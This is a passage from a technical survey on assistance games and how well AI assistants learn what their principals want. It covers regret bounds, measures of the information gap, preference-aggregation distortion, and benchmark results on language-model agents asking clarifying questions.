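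The principal can replace the planner by running its algorithm herself. She sees every θ, so she can work out which joint policy the planner would choose and play her half of it. The assistant can't do this, so it treats each of her actions as a separate learning problem and updates its response to an action only when it sees that action.

The pair's regret is then at most the planner's regret plus the loss from the assistant failing to keep up. This loss depends on how often the principal changes her rule. Suppose she swaps the meanings of "paperclips" and "staples". The assistant earns an average of 22.5 per batch until it notices. If it had heard a word 1,000 times with the old meaning and weighed all its experience equally, its usual response would keep looking better than the mixed batch for more than 600 further uses of the word. The assistant must therefore give more weight to recent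 results, and the principal must change her rule rarely, though she can't keep her first rule for ever because it may be a poor one.

To keep the planner's policy steady, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use an algorithm that often leaves the fractions unchanged, and they reuse the same random numbers in every rounding so that unchanged fractions always produce the same policy. If we ignore logarithms and the number of actions, the planner then changes its policy about √T times in T rounds. Standard methods for learning a target that changes S times lose about √(TS). With S = √T, the loss is about T^(3/4), which is the order of the pair's regret against the 1 − 1/e share. If the principal changed her rule in every round, the same formula would give a loss of order T, which would not guarantee any improvement however long they played.

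The assistant needs to know only its own actions and the reward it receives, and it can be any assistant that is good enough at following a changing target. The theorem also assumes that the principal runs an optimisation algorithm on her own past preferences, which is a much stronger requirement. This is reasonable if she is a program, but a person would at best do something similar by keeping her habits stable.

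### Agreeing on how to announce a change

The pair can do better if they agree on a code before play begins. In the second algorithm, they share a list that matches sequences of the principal's actions to rules for the assistant, and a random string of actions that serves as an alarm. Whenever the principal's policy changes, she plays the alarm and then the sequence for the assistant's new rule. The assistant adopts the rule at once instead of finding it by trial and error. The alarm is long enough that the chance of her playing it by accident during the whole game is at most 1/T.

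This reduces the regret to order √T, again ignoring logarithms. The pair then needs about four times as many rounds to halve the average shortfall, compared with sixteen times as many for the first algorithm. No algorithm can improve on √T in general. Even if the principal has only one possible action, and so can tell the assistant nothing, the assistant still makes on the order of √T mistakes in finding out which of two nearly equally common preferences is more common. It is not known whether a pair can achieve √T without a prior agreement.

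These rates apply to very long games. With two words, three batches and a million rounds, announcing each change of policy takes 44 rounds, 40 for the alarm and 4 for the new rule. The proof allows for about 34,000 changes, so the announcements alone could take more rounds than the game has. The actual number may be much smaller, but the theorem guarantees nothing for a game of this length. It is better evidence for pairing a steady principal with a quick assistant than for how soon a real pair would understand each other.

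### Why no efficient method can promise more

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the share of 1 − 1/e is the best that any efficient algorithm can guarantee. Their proof starts from maximum coverage, the problem of choosing k of many overlapping sets so that together they contain as many elements as possible. In the corresponding assistance game, each element is a possible preference, and each set is an action of the assistant that satisfies the preferences it contains. The principal has k words, which have no effect except as messages, so the pair can use only k of the assistant's actions. Finding the best joint policy therefore means finding the k sets that together cover the most elements.

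Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than a 1 − 1/e share of the best coverage is NP-hard. An assistance algorithm that could approach a larger share in a reasonable number of rounds would provide a fast randomized way to solve such problems. This would mean that RP equals NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. The obstacle is computational, since it remains even if the principal and the assistant share a planner.

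The guarantee also requires that the preferences don't react to what the pair does. Suppose there are three possible preferences, the principal has two words, and an adversary picks each preference after seeing all earlier rounds. The principal and the assistant make their random choices separately, so there is always some preference they convey correctly at most half the time, and the adversary picks that one. The best fixed code in hindsight would have conveyed the preference correctly in at least two-thirds of the rounds. The pair therefore falls short of that code by at least 1/6 per round on average, however long it plays. Few principals' preferences work against them in this way, but their preferences may well depend on what the assistant did before.

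### One preference over a long task

In the model of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, each round is a separate task. Many assistance games instead have one preference that governs a long series of actions. When someone builds a house, for example, each block they place gives the assistant more evidence about the same plan, and a block in the wrong place affects everything that follows. The theorem doesn't cover this case, or cases where the assistant has its own private information.

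The assistant must also see the reward in every round, and people don't usually report how satisfied they are after each action. In *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, Isa, Burden and Ratliff (2026) study a helper that sees only the other party's actions. The two interact repeatedly, and the helper tries to reduce a cost that depends on what both of them do, without observing the cost or working out its formula. They prove that the pair converges to optimal behaviour if the cost changes smoothly and has no false low points where the two could get stuck. They tested the method on a simulated pole-balancing task and with people (80, according to Isa's 2026 poster).

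The smoothness condition excludes the office-supplies example, where the assistant chooses among three separate batches. It suits problems such as setting a temperature or steering a vehicle together, where each party can make small adjustments and see how the other responds. In such problems, the assistant can reach the best result without learning its principal's objective.

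## How is the remaining gap measured?

How close an assistant seems to full information depends on whether one measures its results or its knowledge of θ. It can reach the best result without learning θ, and can also learn a great deal about θ without choosing any better.

### Average, share and worst case

The remaining gap is an average over everything the principal might want. If V is the payoff the assistant achieves, the share of the possible gain that it has recovered is

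$$\frac{V-V_0}{V_{\text{full}}-V_0}$$

In the office-supplies example, a clean answer to "paperclips or staples?" recovers 17.5 of the available 17.78, or 98.4 per cent. A cautious principal may care more about the worst case, which is the largest expected loss for any value of θ.

| What the assistant hears | Average gap | Share recovered | Worst case over θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.78 | 0% | 40 |
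| "Paperclips" or "staples", flipped a tenth of the time | 4.78 | 73.1% | 9 |
| Three messages, cuts at 1/3 and 2/3 | 1.11 | 93.8% | 10 |
| "Paperclips" or "staples", always correct | 0.28 | 98.4% | 5 |
| Three messages, cuts at 4/9 and 5/9 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The noisy answer is much worse on average than the code of equal thirds, but slightly better in the worst case. Under the thirds code, a principal with θ = 2/3 loses 10, because they get the mixed batch, worth 50, instead of 90 paperclips, worth 60. With the noisy answer, the principals at the two extremes lose most, 9 on average. They have a one-in-ten chance of receiving 90 items they have no use for, so the worst-case loss is 90 if we count individual transmission errors instead of averaging over them.

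A useless assistant can look good if its share of the total payoff is mistaken for its share of the possible gain. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives an example about weather forecasts. A participant decides whether to salt a car park, losing 100 points for an untreated freeze and 10 for unnecessary salt. Someone who ignores the forecast and never salts loses 7.96 points on average, while someone who uses it perfectly loses 5.69. If both start with a dollar and a point is worth a cent, they earn about $0.92 and $0.94. Ignoring the forecast therefore earns 98 per cent of the best possible pay, but none of the possible gain.

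The share can also mislead when there is little to gain, by making a small loss look serious. Suppose the assistant already knows that θ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Full information would then be worth only 0.89, and asking "paperclips or staples?" would recover none of it, because the assistant would make the mixed batch after either answer. The share would be zero, even though the principal would be losing less than 2 per cent of what an informed assistant would earn.

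### Which benchmark?

The gap to an informed assistant is what the principal loses because the assistant doesn't fully understand her. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* instead defines assistance regret, which compares the principal and assistant with the best fixed joint policy on the same channel. If the office principal can't send anything, that policy is to make the mixed batch every time. A pair that follows it has practically no assistance regret, but its gap to an informed assistant is still 17.78 per batch.

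The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose this principal gains two words, and the assistant misreads a tenth of what she says. The expected payoff rises from 50 to 63, and the gap to full information falls to 4.78. But assistance regret rises from zero to 4.5 per batch, because the best joint policy can now earn 67.5. Assistance regret is useful for comparing learning algorithms, since no algorithm can get more information through a channel than the channel can carry. A principal deciding whether to pay for a better channel needs to know the gap to full information.

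A third benchmark holds the principal's code fixed and measures how well a perfect reader would do. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses a benchmark of this kind, the performance of a rational agent that sees the same signals as the real decision-maker. No one limited to those signals can do better on average.

Real assistants also make mistakes unrelated to missing information, and comparing an assistant with an informed version of itself helps separate these out. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, made this comparison for language models on 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, where an operator knew facts that were missing from the request and the records. A plan's loss ran from 0 for an optimal plan to 1 for an unworkable one. The best model's first plan had an average loss of 0.03 when it received every fact at the start and 0.60 when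 it had to ask, so most of the 0.60 came from not getting the facts.

### Where the loss arises

These benchmarks divide the gap into three parts. Let V_channel be the payoff of the best joint policy on the channel, and V_code the payoff of a perfect reader of the code that the principal actually uses. Then

$$V_{\text{full}}-V=(V_{\text{full}}-V_{\text{channel}})+(V_{\text{channel}}-V_{\text{code}})+(V_{\text{code}}-V)$$

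The first term is the loss from the channel's limited capacity, the second is the loss from a poor code, and the third is the loss from the assistant misreading the message or choosing badly.

The code of equal thirds loses 1.11, while the channel loses nothing because three clean messages are enough to name the best batch. The code's loss comes entirely from principals with θ between 1/3 and 4/9 or between 5/9 and 2/3. These principals, two-ninths of the total, get the mixed batch but would gain 5 on average from a specialised one. A better channel or reader would not help them unless the principal also moved the cuts.

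All three parts can be present at once. Suppose the principal has two words and uses them to say whether θ is below 1/3. If it is, the assistant makes staples; otherwise it makes the safer mixed batch.

| | Expected payoff | Further loss |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant knows θ | 67.78 | |
| Best code with two words | 67.50 | 0.28 |
| Cut at 1/3, with a perfect reader | 65.00 | 2.50 |
| Cut at 1/3, with the cautious assistant | 58.33 | 6.67 |

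Most of the gap of 9.44 is the assistant's doing, so replacing the channel would be a waste of money.

Wu and colleagues split the reader's loss further, into two parts. They imagine an observer who sees only what the decision-maker chose, knows how those choices relate to the truth, and makes the best decision on that basis. Belief loss is the amount by which this observer would still fall short of a perfect reader, and it arises when the decision-maker fails to tell different signals apart. Optimisation loss is the part the observer could recover, and it arises when the decision-maker distinguishes the signals but responds to them badly.

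Two assistants hear the thirds code, with which an assistant can earn up to 66.67. The first always makes the mixed batch and earns 50. Its choices reveal nothing about what it heard, so its entire loss of 16.67 is belief loss. The second takes "paperclips" to mean staples and "staples" to mean paperclips, and earns only 26.67. But an observer who saw it choose staples would know to make paperclips, and could earn the full 66.67. Its entire loss of 40 is therefore optimisation loss, which correcting that one misunderstanding would remove.

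The method can misjudge that first assistant, which may have understood every word but been too cautious. Its choices would look the same either way. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the split is imprecise when there are few actions to choose from, and suggest asking decision-makers directly what they believe.

### Knowing more and choosing worse

Measuring what the assistant has learned about θ is often easier than measuring what the principal has lost, but using the first to judge the second can be badly misleading, as the office-supplies example shows. For each code, the table gives the amount of information, the average squared error of the assistant's estimate of θ, and the average payoff lost.

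| Code | Bits about θ | Squared error | Payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut, at 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.0208 | 0.28 |
| Cuts at 4/9 and 5/9 | 1.39 | 0.0147 | 0 |
| Cuts at 1/3 and 2/3 | 1.58 | 0.0093 | 1.11 |

The code of equal thirds carries the most information and gives the most accurate estimates, but it has the lowest payoff of the three. It is equally precise over the whole range of θ, while the assistant's choice changes only at 4/9 and 5/9.

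The divergence between the assistant's beliefs and the truth is no better a guide, because it can be large even when the principal loses nothing. Suppose the principal uses the best three-message code, but the assistant thinks she is using equal thirds. When she says "paperclips", θ may lie anywhere above 5/9, but the assistant is certain that it lies above 2/3. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true distribution from the assistant's is infinite, because the assistant has ruled out values that actually occur. Yet the assistant still makes the right batch, 90 paperclips, so the principal loses nothing. A small divergence does guarantee a small loss when payoffs are bounded.

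Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three such measures in their 2016 experiment on instructive demonstrations: the robot's regret, the distance between the inferred and true rewards, and the divergence between the paths that those two sets of rewards predict. Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when measures rise and fall together, was only 0.47. Instructive demonstrations nevertheless did better than expert ones on all three measures. A substitute for regret may therefore be good enough to pick the better of two very different methods, but still be a poor guide to how much a particular principal loses.

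Stand-ins are usually used to reduce computation. In the same paper, for example, the simulated principal plans her demonstrations with a simple distance between features, because calculating regret would be too computationally demanding.

*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a compromise. Many different reward functions lead to the same behaviour, so a question that distinguishes between them may be wasted. The designer therefore specifies when two reward functions count as similar, for example when they rank the options in the same order. The assistant then picks questions that it expects will narrow the possibilities to reward functions similar in this sense. The method was up to 85 per cent better than maximising information at learning rewards that carried over to new settings. It still depends on the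 designer choosing a notion of similarity that matches what the principal cares about.

### Guarantees without a prior

An average gap requires probabilities for θ, which the assistant may not have. Minimax regret needs only the set of values that remain possible. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, define it in three steps. In the notation of the office-supplies example, with Θ′ for the values of θ that fit the principal's answers so far, it is

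$$\min_a\ \max_{\theta\in\Theta'}\Big[\max_{a'}r(a';\theta)-r(a;\theta)\Big]$$

The expression in brackets is what the principal loses if the assistant chooses a and her preference is θ. The assistant finds the largest such loss for each action, then picks the action whose largest loss is smallest. The principal cannot lose more than that amount, whichever θ in the set is true.

Before the principal says anything, the maximum regret is 40 for the mixed batch and 90 for each specialised batch, so the assistant makes the mixed batch. After she says "paperclips", the maximum regret is 5 for 90 paperclips and still 40 for the mixed batch, so the assistant switches to paperclips.

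An older rule, maximin, picks the action with the best guaranteed payoff. If she answers "paperclips", 90 paperclips could be worth as little as 45, while the mixed batch is always worth 50. An assistant that follows maximin therefore makes the mixed batch whatever she answers, so her message has no value. Regan and Boutilier prefer minimax regret because it counts a low payoff against an action only if another action would have done better for the same preferences.

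Minimax regret can also be too cautious for someone who trusts her prior. Suppose the assistant knows only that θ is above 0.2 and considers all those values equally likely. Then 90 paperclips are worth 54 on average, while the mixed batch is worth 50. But the paperclips could fall short of the best choice by up to 54, compared with 40 for the mixed batch, so minimax regret selects the mixed batch.

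Regan and Boutilier tested two ways of choosing questions on random decision problems with 50 unknown rewards. The first always asked about the reward with the widest range of possible values. It cut total uncertainty to 15.6 per cent of its original level, but regret fell slowly. The second gave priority to rewards that affected the current plan or its strongest alternative, and it brought minimax regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions on average, with 67.8 per cent of the uncertainty remaining. The assistant had usually found a nearly optimal plan within 50 questions and needed the remaining questions to prove how good the plan was.

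*Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) combines the average and the worst case. It averages over the assistant's beliefs when it compares two options, then judges each option against the alternative that beats it by the most on average. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) uses only averages, and suggests using the expected value of the next question to decide when to stop asking.

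Tang and colleagues use minimax regret to measure the value of a single missing fact. They calculate how much the safest plan could lose if the planner doesn't know whether the fact holds. In a candy-making task, learning the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800. The best recipe stays the same, so asking about the price could not have avoided the lower profit, and the fact has a regret of zero.

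The regret from not knowing a fact depends on what else the planner knows. In a task about door-to-door rides, not knowing one vehicle's early return time leads to a regret of 0.353 if the planner knows only the official records, but 0.007 if it knows all the other missing facts. For a 25-minute limit on rides, the regret is zero in the first case and 0.141 in the second.

Tang and colleagues also planted "twins", facts that sound just as important as the relevant ones but leave the best plan unchanged. The four models they tested uncovered between 39 and 52 per cent of the relevant facts and between 32 and 41 per cent of the twins. Counting all the facts a model uncovers would give it nearly as much credit for useless questions as for useful ones.

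### One choice for many people

When a single assistant serves many people, θ varies from person to person, and one response may have to do for all of them. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by distortion, a worst-case ratio adapted from the theory of voting:

$$\text{distortion}=\max_{\text{populations}}\ \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility achieved}}$$

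A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means some population gets only half the utility it could have had. Utilities run from 0 to 1. The assistant learns about people's utilities by asking them which of two responses they prefer. Their answers follow the error model Emmons and colleagues used, in which a higher β means fewer mistakes.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

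$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

however many people take part. This is about 1.08 when β = 1, 2.53 when β = 5 and 5.0 when β = 10.

The proof uses a population that can be pictured as the customers of an office supplier, which must choose one product from a long catalogue for all of them. Just under one in five customers wants only paperclips and gets a utility of 1 from them. Everyone else gets 0 from paperclips and 0.1 from any other product. Paperclips have an average utility of 0.199 and every other product 0.080, so paperclips are about 2.5 times as good.

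When β = 5, the paperclip enthusiasts choose paperclips over another product 99 per cent of the time, and the other customers choose against them 62 per cent of the time. With these proportions, paperclips win exactly half of their comparisons, and every other pair of products also splits evenly. The supplier would see the same even splits if the minority wanted staples instead, so it can do no better than guess, however many customers it surveys. The enthusiasts' preference is ten times as strong as the others', but it shifts their choices only about four times as far from an even split.

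The limit gets worse as people become more reliable. People with a low β often choose the worse option when the two are close in value and rarely when they are far apart, so how often they choose each option shows how strongly they prefer one. But the choices of someone who never makes a mistake show only which option she prefers.

The usual ways of training language models on human preferences do worse than this limit. Reinforcement learning from human feedback fits one reward function to everybody's comparisons, as though a single person had made them. For large β, its distortion is at least about β, twice the unavoidable amount. In practice the trained model must also stay close to the original one, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. The proof uses a case where nearly all the comparisons involve a popular response that the original model almost never gives. The trained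 model is effectively choosing between two other responses, which the fitted rewards rank in the wrong order. An alternative, Nash learning, looks for a mixture of responses that no permitted rival would beat on average. Gölz and colleagues prove that it achieves the best possible distortion, whether or not the model must stay close to the original.

Distortion measures the gap for the worst-case population, and the gap may be much smaller for real ones. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. Nash learning gave the worst-served group a distortion of 1.28, and a method that could treat groups differently reduced this to 1.08.

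The measured gap also depends on the benchmark. Brodkey and colleagues describe two equally common types of user who prefer different responses. Each gets 1 from the preferred response and 0 from the other. Giving everyone the same response earns 1/2 on average, while an assistant that recognises the types earns 1. Its distortion is 1/2 because the benchmark is an assistant that must treat everyone alike, so the figure does not mean that it outperforms the best possible assistant.

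Asking the same person more than once can remove the obstacle. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, use the fact that if someone picks the first of two options with probability p, the difference d between her utilities satisfies

$$\beta d=\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\sum_{k\ge 1}\frac{p^{k}-(1-p)^{k}}{k}$$

The probability that k answers all favour the first option is p^k, so k answers from each person are enough to estimate the k-th term. One answer gives only the first term, which is how often answers favour that option. In the paperclip example, the first two terms average zero across the customers, and the third favours paperclips.

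Later terms shrink quickly. The supplier can rank options whose average utilities differ by at least Δ using a number of repetitions per person that grows only with log(1/Δ), and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate. Averaging each person's most likely utilities can require about 1/Δ² repetitions. These results assume that each answer is an independent draw, so a customer who remembers her last answer and repeats it adds no information.

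Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, doubt that the frequency of people's choices measures how much they care. Nearly everyone would choose a text without a spelling mistake over the same text with one, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice, but much more is at stake in the second choice. They prove that comparisons between responses cannot always identify the best language model, even for a single principal and with unlimited data. For example, one model might fix a medical error, which is worth 100 to her, while another makes two small improvements in style, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two comparisons out of three, although the first is better for her overall.

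The office principal avoids this problem because she can compare whole batches. People who train language models compare individual responses, and must then choose a model that does better on some questions and worse on others. Whitfill and Slocum therefore suggest asking how much people would pay for the better response. If those answers are accurate and cover every case, they determine which model is best.

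People made such judgements on more than 25,000 pairs of responses, taking 6 to 10 per cent longer than they did for plain comparisons. A model trained on the stated amounts predicted new amounts with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained on comparisons. This is good evidence that comparisons miss something about how strongly people say they feel. It is weaker evidence that the amounts match what a better response is worth to them, because nobody had to pay.

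## How large is the gap when people instruct current AI systems?

Researchers cannot observe a real person's θ, so experiments with people need a stand-in for the full-information value. Some researchers check how well an AI system predicts choices that its principal makes later. Others set the goal themselves, or remove details from a complete task description, so they know what the system is missing.

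### Telling and showing

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 American adults make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. The participants then made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these to test the agent. One copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 saw a participant's first 13 choices, and another saw only her instructions. Her pay could depend on a lottery that an agent had picked, so she had a reason to write clearly.

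| What the agent received | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| Her choices on two easy questions | 68% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| Her 13 choices | 74% |

An agent that knows nothing about the participant does much better than a coin toss, because some lotteries appeal to almost anyone. Her instructions add 6 percentage points to that, and her choices add 9. The 3-point difference is small but statistically significant (p < 0.001). The study left out six people whose instructions revealed nothing about their preferences, and including them would slightly lower the average gain from instructions.

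Two choices were enough to match the full written instructions when they came from the harder questions. In the easy questions, one lottery was plainly better or had a much higher average prize. Nearly everyone answers such questions the same way, so the answers reveal little.

Written language can convey these preferences better than the participants did. Claude wrote its own version after seeing a participant's 13 choices and the directions she had received, and an agent that used this version did about as well as one that saw the choices. Claude's texts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants'. Participants more often mentioned the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning, while Claude more often mentioned "expected value". Most of the shortfall therefore comes from how the principal puts preferences into words, not from the limits of written language. The improvement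 also depends on the writer. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, its own texts were no better than the participants', but its accuracy rose to 74 per cent when it read Claude's.

Choices worked better than instructions for 46 per cent of participants, instructions worked better for 28 per cent, and the rest did equally well with either. Part of the variation comes from a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. Someone may prefer a smaller prize for certain to an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of the larger prize to a 25 per cent chance of the smaller one. The probabilities in the second pair are a quarter of those in the first, so expected-utility theory predicts that the person will prefer the same prize in both pairs.

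The test offered four opportunities for reversals of this kind. Participants who showed none did about equally well with either agent. Each reversal was associated with a 4.1-point drop in accuracy for the agent that read instructions and a 2.6-point drop for the agent that saw choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that participants who showed reversals have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words but still shape their choices.

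Participants could also pick which of the two agents would act for them. Leaving out ties, 56 per cent picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance. Most picked the agent they believed was better, but they greatly overestimated how much the two differed.

Claude's predictions from people's choices and from their written instructions differed on a quarter of the new questions. Each question had two options, so one prediction had to be right, and the overall scores imply that the one based on choices was right about 57 per cent of the time. When Claude had both sources, it followed the written instructions in 67 per cent of these conflicts, while GPT-5.4 did so in 49 per cent of its own. Claude therefore favoured the source that was less reliable on average, although it may have chosen well when to follow it.

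### How accurate could the agent be?

An agent that knew θ exactly would still not predict every choice, because people do not always choose the same way twice. Suppose a participant picks the lottery she prefers with probability q, whatever the question. A fully informed agent would then be right a fraction q of the time, and the participant, if asked the same question twice, would repeat her choice with probability q² + (1 − q)². The second set of questions contained altered versions of the first, so the experiment does not show how consistent the participants were. The table gives the results for several possible levels of consistency, using 65 per cent as the no-communication value.

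| How often she repeats her choice | Best possible accuracy | Share of the gain from instructions | Share of the gain from 13 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 17% | 26% |
| 90% | 94.7% | 20% | 30% |
| 80% | 88.7% | 25% | 38% |
| 70% | 81.6% | 36% | 54% |

Both channels recovered very little of the available gain if people are perfectly consistent, but the choices recovered over half of it if people repeat themselves 70 per cent of the time. In every row, the instructions provide two-thirds as much gain as the choices, so this comparison doesn't depend on the ceiling.

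A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, predicted 75 per cent of the new ones. This suggests Claude used the choices about as well as a conventional method would. Both had only 13 choices to work from, so 75 per cent may not be the highest accuracy possible.

Accuracy also differs from payoff. In many of the hard pairs, the two lotteries had similar average prizes, so a wrong prediction may cost the participant little. Mistakes on easy pairs cost more, and on those pairs the agent given the choices was right 99 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the agent given the instructions.

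### The same goal in different words

People in the lottery experiment wanted different things, but in *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra gave everyone the same goal. Each participant wrote instructions for an AI agent that would haggle over a used car, once as the buyer and once as the seller. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could find the same car for $22,000, so a deal at $21,000 gained the seller $3,000 and the buyer $1,000. If the agents failed to agree, neither side gained anything. Participants earned more when their agents gained more, and they could run as many practice negotiations as they liked.

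The results still varied at least as widely as when people negotiated for themselves. Chance in the language model would produce some variation even with identical instructions, but participants' measured characteristics explained about 17 per cent of the variation in outcomes, and numerical representations of their texts explained 63 per cent. *Agentic Interactions* (Bronevetsky, 2026), a summary of a talk by Imas, adds that pairs of people most often split the gain equally. Changing the language model made little difference.

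Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to serve one's goal "machine fluency". Their experiment shows that people who want the same thing can get very different results, but it doesn't measure how much they lost by expressing themselves badly. The instructions had to contain a bargaining strategy as well as a goal, so a participant who explained a poor strategy perfectly would still do badly. Any deal in the relevant range of prices also creates the same total of $4,000, so what one principal loses on the price, the other gains, and weak instructions waste money overall only when they prevent a deal.

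### Removing details from a task

Researchers can measure the gap more easily if they start with a complete task description and compare how the system performs when it gets every detail, when some details are removed, and when some are removed but it can ask about them.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured this gap using 500 real reports of software problems, which GPT-4o condensed into vaguer versions. GPT-4o also played the user, answering the models' questions from the full report. The models rarely asked anything unless instructed to, so the main test required them to interact with the user. In that test, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89 per cent as many problems as it did with the full reports.

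That figure is a share of the total score, not of the gap. No model improved by more than 74 per cent when it could ask questions, so Claude Sonnet 4 must have reached at least 51 per cent of its full score without asking any. Asking therefore recovered at most 78 per cent of the gap.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks in which models could ask questions but did not have to. Each task had three to five gaps, such as a missing value or two contradictory requirements. A model passed a task if at least one of its three attempts succeeded. The researchers kept only tasks that models passed at most 5 per cent of the time when they could not ask.

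Tang and colleagues tested newer models on their planning tasks, but not with facts missing and no questions allowed. A plan's loss cannot exceed 1, so treating the loss without questions as 1 gives the largest share of the gap that the models could have recovered. The table converts each loss to a score out of 100 and, for the same reason, treats the score without questions in Trinh and colleagues' tasks as zero.

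| Benchmark | Model and task | All details given | Details missing, no questions | Details missing, questions allowed | Share of gap recovered, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, software (full score set to 100) | 100 | at least 51 | 89 | 78% |
| Trinh and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 90.7 | 5 or less | 39.3 | 43% |
| Trinh and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 88.7 | 5 or less | 35.3 | 40% |
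| Trinh and colleagues | GPT-5.4, databases | 86.0 | 5 or less | 17.3 | 20% |
| Trinh and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1 | 5 or less | 9.4 | 14% |
| Trinh and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7 | 5 or less | 5.3 | 6% |
| Trinh and colleagues | GPT-5.4, software | 67.3 | 5 or less | 1.3 | 2% |
| Tang and colleagues | GPT-6.1 Sol, planning | 97.1 | not tested | 39.7 | 41% |
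| Tang and colleagues | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, planning | 74.2 | not tested | 18.1 | 24% |
| Tang and colleagues | Gemini 3.8 Flash, planning | 94.2 | not tested | 20.3 | 22% |
| Tang and colleagues | GLM-5.3 Flash, planning | 82.7 | not tested | 2.1 | 3% |

The model that had to ask recovered far more than the models that could choose whether to ask, which suggests that much of the loss comes from that choice. But the tasks also differ. In Trinh and colleagues' tasks, a model fails if it misses a single gap, so each answer is worthless without the others. A model with an 80 per cent chance of resolving each of four independent gaps would resolve all four only 41 per cent of the time, so a model can score low despite a fair amount of useful communication.

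### Too few questions, or the wrong ones

Trinh and colleagues measured the share of gaps each model resolved and the share of its questions that were relevant, meaning they concerned a real gap. GPT-5.4 asked too few questions and resolved only 23 per cent of the gaps in the database tasks and 27 per cent in the software tasks, although more than half of its questions were relevant. Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved 59 per cent of the database gaps, but nearly two-thirds of its questions on those tasks were irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the database tasks, where it resolved 61 per cent of the gaps and 54 per cent of its questions were relevant. On the software tasks, its questions were poor and it missed most of the gaps.

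Newer models have the same problems in Tang and colleagues' planning tasks. GLM-5.3 Flash asked only 0.6 questions per task, even though it was told that its first plan would count. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 8.2, and on the easiest tasks it recovered up to 82 per cent of the gap. On 17 larger tasks it asked an average of 11.2 questions but recovered at most 13 per cent. There it learned 37 per cent of the facts that affected the best plan and 39 per cent of the similar-sounding facts that didn't, so it needed to choose its questions better.

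The models could revise a rejected plan up to twice. GLM-5.3 Flash cut its average loss from 0.98 to 0.62 this way, while still asking almost no questions. Rejection is also a useful form of communication, but outside a test it may come only after the plan has failed.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated people who leave some of their requirements unsaid. In tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 per cent. Every other model asked in 5 per cent or fewer. Together, the models asked 609 questions, of which 24 per cent concerned something the user had left out, 53 per cent something the user had already said, and 23 per cent neither.

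Even when agents asked about an omitted requirement, they often failed to meet it. In information tasks, agents that asked went on to meet the requirement in only 10 of 33 cases, while agents that worked from the original requests met the same requirements 61 per cent of the time. In tasks that required an action, such as changing a setting, agents that asked met the requirement in 14 of 20 cases. The samples are small, and the simulated users' answers also limited what the agents could learn.

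The kind of missing detail affects whether an agent asks about it. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 48 tasks where the goal, the background information or the restrictions were unclear. When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks the agents completed fell by 57 percentage points. When the restrictions were unclear, the agents completed nearly as many tasks as usual, but the share of runs that stayed within the restrictions fell by 73 points.

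Because nobody answered the agents' questions in that experiment, Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of answers by assigning each run that contained a question the same system's average result with full details. By this estimate, questions would let agents complete much of the unfinished work but prevent few of the violations. The estimate is generous, since it assumes that any question brings a complete answer. Questions probably help less with violations because an agent that doesn't know about a restriction can finish the job without any sign of trouble, whereas an agent without a clear goal gets stuck and notices that something is missing.

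Systems that do ask may also ask too early or too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 of 100 sessions with incomplete office tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The two models that asked did so, on average, almost halfway through their work. Asking everything at the start would avoid wasted work, but a system may not yet know what to ask. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 ask about database tasks without first looking at the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61 to 11 per cent.

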